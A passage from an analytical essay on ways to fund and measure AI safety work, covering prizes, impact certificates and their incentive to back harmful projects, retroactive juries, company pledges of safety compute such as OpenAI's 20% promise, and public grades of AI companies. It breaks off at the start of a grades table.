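Companies may also try to influence the specification. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with a product close to market have a strong reason to lobby for rules that fit it and exclude their rivals. They suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money.

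A large prize also gives teams a reason to keep their results secret, which is seriously harmful in a field that depends on sharing tools and failed attempts. Several teams may then solve the same intermediate problem separately. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the teams publish them. Dividing the money this way may lead to less novel work. In a software contest with 184 participants, cited by Kudymowa and colleagues, giving all the money to the winner produced more novel work than sharing it among several entrants. But another study in their review found that, over a series of contests, winner-take-all prizes discouraged people who had won nothing the first time.

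Karnofsky worried most about choosing the wrong problem. A billion-dollar prize would be meant to pull people away from their existing work, and it would be unfortunate to announce one and then realise that a different prize would have been better. The more attention a prize attracts, the more harm this mistake does. Several prizes of $10 million would limit the damage and could appeal to different kinds of researchers, but a funder would have to define and judge each one.

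Finally, many researchers can't afford to work for a prize they may not win. Suppose five teams each have a one-in-five chance of winning $10 million, and each must spend $2 million to compete. The expected winnings just cover the cost, but four teams will each lose $2 million. If the funder instead gives each team $1 million in advance and offers a $5 million prize, it still spends $10 million, and each losing team loses half as much. Delaney recommends combining push funding (the advance) and pull funding (the prize) in this way, although the funder then has to decide which teams should get the advance.

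He also argues that donors whose investments are growing fast can do more by paying later, perhaps more than twice as much. One reader objected that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the researchers do. If both can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to a researcher than £1 million today. It may be worth much less to a team that has to pay salaries now, particularly since the collapse of FTX nearly left the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize unpaid. The Center for Global Development proposes a permanent institution that would hold donors' money so that entrants could trust such promises. But money set aside for a prize can't fund grants while the funder waits for a winner.

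## Paying afterwards for impact

Unlike the prizes described so far, retroactive funding doesn't need a target written in advance. Judging impact afterwards should also be easier than forecasting it, but researchers need salaries years before the reward arrives. Impact certificates are one proposed solution. Investors cover the early costs and receive a share of the later payment.

Paul Christiano proposed certificates in 2014, before he founded ARC. In his version, a certificate represented the credit for a good deed, and a donor was supposed to value owning it as much as having done the deed. In 2015 he and Katja Grace of AI Impacts tested this by offering to buy certificates for things people had already done. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, later argued for retroactive funding of public goods. Manifund's retrospective, *What happened to impact markets?* (2026),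 credits Christiano's and Buterin's proposals with inspiring the platform.

Denis Drescher and colleagues at the Impact Markets project had worked out a detailed design by 2022. Their certificate gives its owner a right to part of whatever a funder later pays for the project it covers, much as co-authors of a prize essay might agree to split the winnings. They set aside the question of who morally deserves the credit.

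### From first investment to final sale

The people who run a project issue the certificate and must specify in it what they will do, by when, and who owns which share. Investors can't value a promise to "do something for AI safety", and a vague certificate would let a team sell the same work twice under two descriptions. Drescher's team therefore wanted each certificate to cover a single, dated piece of work, such as one paper, with the written agreement of everyone who could claim a share.

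Suppose a team needs $100,000 in 2027 to build a tool that finds hidden triggers in AI models. Investors give the tool a 30% chance of working, and they expect a foundation to pay $500,000 for it in 2029 if it works.

| Date | Event | Expected value of the whole certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The team sells 80% to investors for $100,000 and keeps 20% | 30% × $500,000 = $150,000 |
| 2028 | The tool finds planted triggers in a small model, and the chance of success rises to 60% | $300,000 |
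| 2029 | The tool works on a large model, and the foundation buys the certificate | $500,000 |

If the tool succeeds, the investors receive $400,000 and the team receives $100,000 on top of the salaries it has already drawn. If the tool fails, the certificate is worth nothing and the investors lose their $100,000. In 2027 they have a 30% chance of receiving the $400,000, so their expected payout is $120,000, a 20% return over two years. An investor who wants to leave early can sell in 2028, when the 80% share is worth $240,000.

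The foundation never reads the team's proposal, but its preferences still affect which teams get money. If it starts paying more in 2028 for audits of AI agents and less for finding triggers, investors will expect the same in future. They will then pay more for new audit certificates, and audit teams will find it easier to start work. This depends on investors trusting the foundation to pay. If they think there is only an even chance that it will still be buying in 2029, the certificate is worth $75,000 in 2027 and the team can't raise its $100,000.

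Drescher's team illustrated the benefit to funders with invented numbers. A funder who gives $10,000 to each of 100 projects, ten of which succeed, spends $100,000 per success. If it paid $80,000 for each finished success, it would save $200,000 in total, but investors would have to pay for the 90 failures. Investors who choose no better than the funder also spend $100,000 per success, and they get back at most $80,000.

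The team answered that investors often know founders personally, so they might find projects with a 20% chance of success where the funder could manage only 10%. Each success would then cost investors $50,000. The team also suggested that founders might keep half of the $80,000, but this would leave investors with $40,000, less than they had spent. Founders could keep at most $30,000 without investors losing money. A certificate market therefore saves the funder money only if investors are much better than the funder at choosing projects, and it suits early, uncertain work better than a programme that nearly always succeeds.

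The final price is also hard to set. If a project costs $1 and produces something worth $10 to the funder, an ordinary grant leaves the funder $9 better off. A funder that pays the full $10 afterwards gains nothing, and the surplus goes to investors and founders. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed a lower price for a round of certificates in 2024. Buyers would pay the amount they would have granted in advance, divided by the chance of success. A conference that deserved a $20,000 grant and had a 50% chance of success would earn $40,000 if it succeeded.

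One reader found a case where this rule sets too high a price. A project costs $10, and the funder gives it a 1% chance of producing something worth $100. An investor who knows more backs it anyway, and it succeeds. Dividing the $10 cost by the 1% chance gives a price of $1,000, ten times what the result is worth. The funder could use the investor's estimate of the chance instead, but investors would then gain by claiming that every success had been a long shot.

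### When harm costs investors nothing

A certificate's price can't fall below zero, however much damage the project does. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt built the main objection to certificates on this fact in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), and they credit Ryan Carey with probably noticing the problem first. Cotton-Barratt was no enemy of the idea, having worked with Drescher on rules for what a certificate should contain. The argument has four premises:

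1. Some projects might do great good or great harm, and nobody can tell which in advance.
2. The owners of a certificate profit from the good but pay nothing for the harm.
3. Investors who want a profit care about what buyers will pay, and will back a project that they expect to be harmful overall if the price is right.
4. The price depends on the most enthusiastic buyer who might turn up, so careful buyers can't bring it down by refusing to buy.

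A hypothetical project costs $0.2 million and is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $3 million of harm. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, assuming that a buyer pays the full value of a good result.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the world, before costs | +1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Value of the certificate | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Investors' profit after costs | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

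Investors expect to make $0.3 million from a project that everyone, including them, expects to do $1 million of net harm. With these stakes, a project is worth its cost only if its chance of a good outcome is above 80%, but the market would fund any project with a chance above 20%, because investors would expect to profit from it.

It would also push founders towards riskier versions of good projects. If the same team could spend its $0.2 million on a safe version certain to do $0.4 million of good, investors would make $0.2 million from it, but $0.3 million from the dangerous version.

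Under the fourth premise, the problem gets worse as more buyers join. Suppose each potential buyer has a 90% chance of being careful enough to refuse the certificate if the project succeeds. With only one buyer, the certificate is worth $0.05 million at the start and nobody will invest. With ten who decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pay, so the certificate is worth about $0.33 million. Five buyers are enough to make the project profitable. Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, since a bad project needs only one grantmaker to like it, but that grantmaker has to decide before anyone knows how the project turned out.

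This problem is especially serious in AI safety because the same research can make AI systems both safer and more capable, as training on people's ratings did. A team studying how a model represents information might learn how to detect deception, or might show companies how to train stronger models more cheaply. If the work leads to a working deception detector, someone will buy its certificate. If it mainly speeds up development, investors lose only what they paid, and a company may well reward the team anyway. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also mention research that draws attention to dangerous information, outreach that backfires, and projects that intensify competition between AI companies. The worst harms may appear years later and have many causes, so even a buyer who wanted to account for them might not know about them.

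### What the replies leave unsolved

Drescher had already named the problem "distribution mismatch" and proposed that buyers estimate the expected value a project had before it began, and pay no more than that, however well it turned out. This rule targets the third premise, because the project in the example would then be worth nothing to buyers even if it succeeded, so investors would not fund it. The full rule is more complicated, to prevent a team from launching a safe project and adding a dangerous part later.

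The rule works if all likely buyers follow it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt they would, because "buy impact that you like" is simpler and more appealing. They also expect hindsight to distort the estimates, since a project's success tends to look inevitable afterwards. In the example, a buyer would have to misremember a 50% chance of success as more than 75% before the project seemed worthwhile, even ignoring its cost. But if the possible harm were $1.2 million instead of $3 million, misremembering the chance as 55% would be enough. Hindsight can also make the possible harm seem smaller, because a buyer looking at a success has only a vague idea of the disaster that didn't happen.

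Others have challenged the second premise by proposing to make harm expensive. One reader suggested that each team put down a deposit, which a funder could destroy if the project proved harmful. A deposit of $0.6 million would remove investors' expected profit in the example, and anything larger would deter them. However, this assumes that evaluators always detect the harm. If they detected it only a fifth of the time, the deposit would have to be $3 million, 15 times the cost of the project. Few researchers could raise that much, and deposits of that size would stop good projects as well as bad ones.

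Compulsory insurance would tie up less of a team's own money. The insurer would set its premium by forecasting the project's harm, and would pay for whatever harm a trusted board later judged it to have caused. In the example, a fair premium is $1.5 million, so the project would never start. Insurers, who have money at stake, would do the forecasting, and the board would only have to make occasional judgments. But the team would have to buy insurance before starting work, when it might not be planning to sell a certificate, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

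Sceptics couldn't correct the price by betting against the certificate either. The $0.5 million price is an accurate forecast of what buyers will pay, so anyone who bet on a lower figure would lose money on average.

A marketplace could instead screen projects and refuse to list dangerous ones, or exclude whole fields. Both responses challenge the first premise. Screening brings back some of the proposal review that certificates were meant to avoid, though checking for serious harm may take less time than estimating a project's full value. It also requires someone with the power to remove a certificate, which is why Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were particularly worried about decentralised markets. Excluding risky fields would be more reliable, but the fields they considered most dangerous were work on catastrophic risks caused by people, including risks from AI, and building the community that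 does this work. A market without these fields could still fund bed nets, but it would be of little use to a safety funder.

Finally, organisers could admit only careful buyers, which attacks the fourth premise. Drescher's team acknowledged that this has a limit, because nobody can stop a person with money and a large following from announcing that they will reward work they like. The team argued that certificates shouldn't be blamed for a risk that exists anyway, and that ordinary investors and prize contests can reward harmful gambles too. They can, but an open promise to pay for good results encourages gambles of every kind, while a prize with stated criteria encourages only those that might meet the criteria. A market could also reward people for recruiting new and less careful buyers.

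The replies work best in combination and on a small scale. A single foundation that bought certificates only from projects it had screened, and always considered what it would have expected of them beforehand, would avoid most of the danger, but it would also give up most of what distinguishes a market from a grant programme.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also applied their argument to the people building these markets. If founders can later sell certificates for having created a successful market, they too gain if it succeeds and lose nothing if it causes harm. The two therefore wanted funders to pay for such work only in advance. Drescher's team replied that its members weren't trying to get rich, said it would set up a working group on the risks, and promised not to run another contest the following month.

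### What organisers have tried

Alexander and Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, ran the best-documented trial in 2023. They promised at least $20,000 for projects related to forecasting, and investors put $33,220 into 18 of them. Six months later, five judges valued each project and the organisers took the median, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*. At those prices, the certificates were worth $21,125 and only one project made money for its investors. The organisers then chose to pay more for two projects they especially liked, which raised the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

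The total includes the shares that founders had kept. In the two projects that received extra money, the founders' shares came to $4,324, so investors as a group got back at most $26,801 and lost at least 19%. The money was concentrated in a few projects, and 13 of the 18 were worth about $2,200 between them. The best investment was $300 for all the shares in a project to teach rationality at the University of Maryland. The project attracted 60 students instead of the expected ten, and the organisers paid $7,500 for it.

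Alexander showed how uncertain that valuation was. He could justify a price of $100,000 by guessing how many students would go on to donate or do useful work. He settled on much less, partly because this reasoning would make education look better than nearly everything else and partly because the classes had little to do with forecasting. The judges now knew how many students had attended, but they still had to guess what the classes would lead to.

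The judges disagreed most about an attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges thought all 18 projects were worth combined, but the median valuation was $1,000. The project wasn't finished, so the judges had to forecast its success as ordinary grantmakers would. Alexander offered its backers a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if it succeeded.

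Investors also failed to predict what the judges would want. Their largest investment was $8,000 to subsidise real-money prediction markets, and the judges couldn't see why those markets needed a subsidy. Nobody invested in *The Base Rate Times*, a news site built on forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. In comments that Astral Codex Ten published, Manifund's organiser gave it 6 and wanted more frequent evaluations and a way for people without much wealth to invest.

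The 2024 round was more ambitious. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* explains that Alexander gave some applicants ordinary grants and let the rest issue certificates. More than 50 proposals were open to investors, on subjects that included AI alignment, biotechnology and chicken law. Investors could use any winnings only for charity. The Long-Term Future Fund, SFF, another charitable fund and Alexander, through his next round of grants, expressed interest in buying successful projects a year later, but none promised a fixed sum. Alexander had picked his favourites for ordinary grants first, so investors could profit from his later purchases only by spotting value that he had missed.

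The following year, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced awards to 42 new projects. Near the end, Alexander wrote, "I haven't gotten to the impact certificates yet", apparently meaning those from 2024. An investor could reasonably conclude that a busy funder will put new grants ahead of retroactive payments. Each such delay lowers what investors should pay for the next certificate.

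Certificates played a smaller part in the AI Worldviews Contest, which Open Philanthropy ran in 2023 for essays that might change its views on AI. The prizes were $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Manifund had no formal role in the contest, but with Open Philanthropy's permission it let writers sell shares in their possible winnings and offered to buy 5% of any good-faith entry for $50. A writer with more than a 2% chance of a first prize would do better on average by keeping the share, but a writer who needed money might prefer the certain $50. Manifund lists 12 entries. The certificates spread the contest's risk among more people but didn't change how entries were judged.

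The contest also led to a retroactive payment. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the funder gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risk that it had not specifically funded. The funder considered the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views. The award can't have caused the tournament, though it may encourage others to do similar work. The funder already knew the recipient well, having recommended $6.3 million in grants for its future research.

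Drescher and his colleagues moved on to AI Safety Impact Markets. The platform collected information about which small projects knowledgeable donors supported, so that other donors could follow them, and published the total budget of interested donors. By 2023 it had put off trading for profit, and tradable "impact credits", modelled on carbon credits, remained a plan.

By 2026 Manifund had concluded that small trials "didn't pan out" because the complications weren't worth it for such small sums. When it proposed a conference session on the future of impact markets, nobody signed up, even though Christiano and Alexander were both speaking there. Manifund still thinks markets are the best way to coordinate large-scale philanthropy, but its representative told readers of *What happened to impact markets?* that the current plan was not "full steam ahead".

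Manifund now suggests that founders set up ordinary companies. Small funders could buy shares early, and a large funder could later pay the company a prize or invest at a higher price. Company law already settles who owns what, but it does much less to address unpriced harm, because shareholders can't normally lose more than they invested.

### Grading old grants by later ones

Manifund has also begun calculating what its past grants would be worth if they had been investments. *When you donate can matter more than where* values Manifund's early support for Timaeus, a safety research group that later merged into Resolution. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Resolution received $160 million in 2026, and Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. Applying the same multiple to its own $143,000 contribution, Manifund gets $7.6 million,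 more than it has given out through all its regrantors (people to whom it delegates grantmaking).

The 20% is a guess, and at 5% the stake would be worth $1.9 million. The larger problem is that the calculation measures how much another funder liked the organisation. *Regranting in 2026* uses the same approach for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and estimates a tenfold return from the roughly $20 million that it thinks Apollo raised in 2026. If Manifund rewarded its regrantors by these figures, they would do best by guessing what Coefficient Giving will want to fund in three years. That skill could be useful if Coefficient Giving is right, but if it is wrong, the regrantors would earn their highest returns by anticipating its mistakes.

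### Juries that return every year

A reader of Delaney's post on prizes proposed a series of prizes covering ten years, starting with 2027. One year after each of these years, a jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year. Another jury would judge the same year after two years, another after three, and so on up to ten. The 100 prizes would total $1 billion, with payments beginning in 2028, peaking at $100 million in 2037 and ending in 2046.

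The repetition partly answers the objection about harm. Suppose a project looks good for three years and then turns out to have helped someone build a dangerous system. If it had won every prize awarded for its year by then, it would keep $30 million but lose its chance at the remaining $70 million. Someone who sold a certificate to a funder after one year would keep the full price. A jury still can't charge anyone for harm, so a risky project's expected prize is never below zero.

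People also value money more the sooner they receive it. To a researcher who discounts future income at 20% a year, the ten prizes for a single year's work are worth about $42 million at the time of the work. About half of that value, and so about half of the incentive, would come from the first three prizes, whose juries know least about the work's consequences.

Hindsight would bias all ten juries, and it might bias the later ones more. They would know which approach to alignment had won, and might overlook a team that had sensibly tested an alternative and shown that it didn't work. A funder could reduce this bias by having a panel write down each project's possible benefits and harms at the start, and giving that record to every jury. A certificate's early price can't serve as the record because it leaves out the harms.

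Rewarding luck can be reasonable. If one team has a 30% chance of a breakthrough and another has a 10% chance, paying for breakthroughs gives the first team three times the expected reward, as it should. But a prize for whoever did the *most* good favours risky projects. Suppose one project is certain to do 1 unit of good, while each of 20 others has an independent 10% chance of doing 5 units and otherwise does nothing. On average, the safe project does twice as much good as any of the others, yet there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will beat it. The proposal allows juries to split the prize, and dividing it in proportion to results would help.

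The bias toward famous work may be harder to correct, because jurors can reward only work they have heard of. The first prize would bring its winner attention, and later juries would start from a list of previous winners. Averaging the ten juries' verdicts wouldn't remove this bias, because they would all share it. *The $100,000 Truman Prize* describes a small attempt to counter it by rewarding valuable work whose authors had given up public credit. Someone still has to know about the work and nominate it, and a committee of well-respected people makes the decision.

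Austin Chen of Manifund would instead make prestige the main reward. In a comment on Delaney's post, he suggested a "Nobel prize for ai safety", in which a trusted panel would choose each year's best research, policy and fieldbuilding. This would cost far less than $1 billion, but the panel would judge the work once, early on, and never revise its verdict. Delaney would rather wait until superintelligent AI systems can decide who deserves the money. Those systems might know far more about which work led to which outcomes, but researchers would have to guess today what they will reward, and funders would have to trust them.

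## Shares of budget, computing power and staff

Several proposals measure safety work by its inputs, usually as a share of some larger total, because spending figures can be ready within months. Companies already keep accounts of their payroll and computing costs. A jury that waits ten years to judge research can't tell a government whether an AI company is making a serious effort on safety now. The share depends on what counts as safety work and what counts toward the total, and so far companies have mostly decided both themselves.

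### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known proposal, calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that bigger models alone wouldn't solve the problems they listed and that few researchers were working on those problems, citing estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They conceded that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the problems in time, but thought that more of it might reduce the risks.

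They did not calculate the figure of one third. They call it comparable to spending on capabilities, but if the rest of the budget went to capabilities, safety would get half as much. The estimate of 1% to 3% is a share of papers, so it doesn't show how far budgets were from the target. Their list of eligible research is broad. Besides interpretability and the supervision of advanced systems, it includes work on bias and on defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, which Delaney and colleagues left out when they counted companies' safety papers.

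A company can reach the target in ways with very different effects. Suppose it spends $5 million on safety and $95 million on capabilities. It could raise safety spending to $47.5 million and leave capabilities alone, or move about $28 million from capabilities to safety. It could also cut capabilities spending to $10 million, which would slow the company drastically without funding any more safety research.

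The source of the computing power used for safety research also affects risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra computing power for safety from either its customers or its capability research. In the main example, a unit taken from capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 25% more than a unit taken from customers, mostly because slower progress gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays better products. The 25% figure depends on assumed risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so it only illustrates the trade-off.

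A company could instead commit a share of its profits or of its researchers' hours. Auditors already check profits, but a share of profits pays nothing in a loss-making year, and a fast-growing company may spend everything it earns on chips. A share of hours is steadier because researchers still work in years when the company makes a loss. However, it counts a leading scientist's hour the same as a new graduate's, and neither can do much on large models without computing power.

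### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge covered 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", so anything it secured later would not count. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't state the amount or explain whether "secured" included chips on order. It called the Superalignment team its chief basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so their work on aligning superintelligent AI could also count toward the 20%. Safety work on existing products such as ChatGPT was separate.

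News reports differed on what the 20% was a share of. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* said "today's secured computing power", which is close to the original wording. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and described the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include later purchases.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said that its quarterly budgets were far smaller and that OpenAI routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

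One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had already replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. In the passages Kahn quotes, they don't address the missing computing power. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed, as it had said in July 2023, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. But this commitment differed from the earlier one because it covered every kind of safety work and no longer tied the percentage to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

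Kahn's sources were anonymous and described only one team, while the promise allowed for contributions from other teams. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. But it closed the team that was meant to do most of the work, and it hasn't published the amount promised or how it is calculated, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept the promise.

### One percentage, very different amounts

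Suppose that the chips a company has in July 2023 can do 100 units of work a year, and that its computing power doubles every year. Over the next four years it will do

∫₀⁴ 100 × 2ᵗ dt = 100 × 15 / ln 2 ≈ 2,164 units

of work in total. The table shows how much of this goes to safety under three readings of a 20% pledge.

| Promise | Units for safety over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
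| 20% of total computing power as it grows | 433 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 80 | 3.7% |
| 5% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 20 | 0.9% |

Under the most generous reading, safety would get more than 20 times as much computing as under the least generous. Under the middle reading, it would get only 1.7% of the company's computing in the fourth year. A company could also deliver the 20 units in the last row as one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth. After a year, its safety researchers would have had less than 1% of the computing the company had done, and the company could truthfully say it was on schedule.

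Faster growth widens the gap. According to Gan, Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a company's computing power grew at that rate for four years, 20% of the growing total would come to about 3,680 units, or 46 times as much as 20% of the July 2023 chips.

A company can still reasonably promise a percentage of a fixed base, because it can't know how many chips it will have in four years. But a quantity, such as a number of chip-hours each year, would be clearer than a percentage that readers may apply to the wrong total.

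### What counts as safety spending

The numerator is just as flexible. A company with a research budget of $1 billion might spend $40 million on alignment and interpretability, $20 million on tests for dangerous abilities, $80 million on security and $70 million on moderating its products. Another $150 million might go to preference training, which uses people's ratings to improve a model's answers. The remaining $640 million would pay for making models more capable.

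| Counted as safety | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities | $60 million | 6% |
| The same, plus product moderation | $130 million | 13% |
| The same, plus security | $140 million | 14% |
| The same, plus preference training | $210 million | 21% |
| The same, plus all three | $360 million | 36% |

Security, moderation and preference training can each reasonably be counted as safety work. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, so security contributes to safety. Moderation prevents some harmful uses, and preference training serves both safety and sales. Without changing any of its projects, a company passes the one-third test if it counts all three and falls far below it if it counts none.

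The company can also shrink the denominator. If it reclassifies $400 million of training runs as product development, its research budget falls to $600 million. The narrow safety share then rises from 6% to 10%, and the broad one from 36% to 60%. Somebody would have to justify counting exactly half of preference training as safety, though that might seem fairer.

Tax authorities have long faced this problem, because many countries subsidise business research through the tax system. The closest parallel to a one-third rule is a Chinese scheme that cut a company's tax rate from 25% to 15% if its research spending exceeded a set share of its sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that reported research spending rose, but that part of the increase came from companies relabelling other administrative costs as research. It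 estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending. If a quarter of an AI company's reported safety spending were relabelled costs from elsewhere in the business, a declared share of one third would really be 25%.

The Chinese scheme also increased real research, so a spending target may still achieve something, though relabelling is a reason to expect less from it. Britain's tax authority estimated that error and fraud made up 16.7% of the cost of research tax reliefs in 2020–21, a figure that includes honest mistakes and false claims unrelated to relabelling. Both governments could inspect companies' records and impose penalties, but nobody has comparable powers over a voluntary pledge on AI safety. Safety work is also harder to distinguish from capabilities work than research is from office costs.

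### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published what appears to be the only recent estimate of the share of a leading company's resources that goes to safety. Gan reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, according to best-effort labels. That week may not be typical, and the result depends on how Anthropic labelled work that served both safety and other purposes.

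The 6% is also a share of research computing, not of all computing. Anthropic's share registration documents, which Gan cites, imply that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. If they accounted for exactly 27% and the rest was all research, 6% of research computing would be about 4.4% of the total. The true share could be lower, because the rest also includes free users and the company's internal use.

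Safety's share of research spending can also stay the same while its share of total spending falls. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had received 6% of research spending in both years, its share of the total would have fallen from 4.5% to 3%.

Figures on staff have similar problems. Kahn reported that about 25 people remained on OpenAI's Superalignment team when it closed, but other safety researchers worked elsewhere in the company. Across the field, Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. The estimate gives no total workforce from which to calculate a share, and like the two totals for Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025, it depends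 on what counts as AI safety work.

### Checking the amount and the purpose

The main argument for input measures is that an auditor can check them now, because spending on wages and chips leaves records. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or serving users. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, since both may involve training similar models on the same chips. Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so an auditor would need records that the company may not keep.

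AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that the US government require leading companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. Donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits would also count. A company could still use its safety allocation to improve its products, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the benefits for free. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25% once the rules were working.

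Requiring publication could also distort research, because a company might keep its best models and methods out of the published work, making it less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors rule on further requests. This approach makes classification less important but still requires judgement.

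The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional measure instead of a permanent minimum. If automated AI research passed a risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the risky activities into safety research or wider use of existing AI. The US government has so far adopted neither approach. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for internal controls and independent auditors, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of computing power for safety.

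Even a perfect audit would not show whether the research was good, so Gan had to assume how much learning a given share produces. In the model, half of the safety learning at the starting share of 5% needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. Doubling the share to 10% therefore raises the rate of learning by ½ × (√2 − 1), or about 21%. If the extra resources went to poor projects, the true gain could be close to zero, even though the company would still report 10%.

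Spending targets can also penalise efficiency. If a team finds a way to run a $10 million experiment for $2 million, its company's safety share falls unless the savings go to more safety research. A team under pressure to meet a target might keep using the expensive method, which would distort spending even if the company reported its costs accurately and every experiment concerned safety.

### A grant that depends on hiring

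Funders can reduce the problem by judging a team's quality before they pay for its inputs. Coefficient Giving did this with its largest AI safety grant, which went to Resolution, a team led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Resolution had existed only since June 2026 and announced the grant in July, so the funder had almost no results from the new organisation to judge.

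Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on a combination of "hiring success and compute needs". Almost a third of the money depends on inputs. This is a sensible way to fund a new organisation, which can't use $160 million well until it has enough researchers, and it lets the funder keep any money Resolution doesn't need.

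The condition could still affect whom Resolution hires. Suppose an organisation would receive the second part of a similar grant once it had 60 researchers, but it had found only 50 good ones. It would have a strong reason to lower its standards for the last ten. Resolution's announcement gives no such target, and "hiring success" could cover quality as well as numbers.

Coefficient Giving also encourages its strongest grantees to consider how they could achieve more by spending more, including on computing power and salaries. It says that not every organisation should grow, but a grantee whose main funder encourages it to consider spending more may propose a larger budget than it needs. As a safeguard, the funder could have outside experts read a sample of the first year's research before releasing the rest of the money. Resolution may suit such a review better than most, since it argues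 that theoretical research offers more ways to check a result against the truth than work aimed at raising a score.

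## Public grades for AI companies

A company could spend a third of its budget on safety research and still release its products carelessly. Several outside groups therefore grade AI companies on their wider conduct. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and covers nine companies.

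Companies aren't paid for good grades, but the Future of Life Institute says in a two-page summary that it hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", because competition may otherwise reward profits over safety. Safety research is a small part of what it grades. One of the 37 indicators covers the research a company publishes, and another covers its support for outside researchers through money, mentoring or access to models.

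### From evidence to a letter

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. They used companies' documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They sorted this material into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers considered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
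| Current harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for identifying and handling severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of internal use, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing policies and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models, incident reporting, voluntary commitments, lobbying |

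Seven volunteers then graded the companies. Six are academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the seventh runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They worked from written standards: in the current harms domain, for instance, an A means no meaningful safety failures, a C means occasional moderate failures with serious harms mostly under control, and an F means widespread failures.

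The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' marks within each domain and then averaged the six domains with equal weight.

| Company | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
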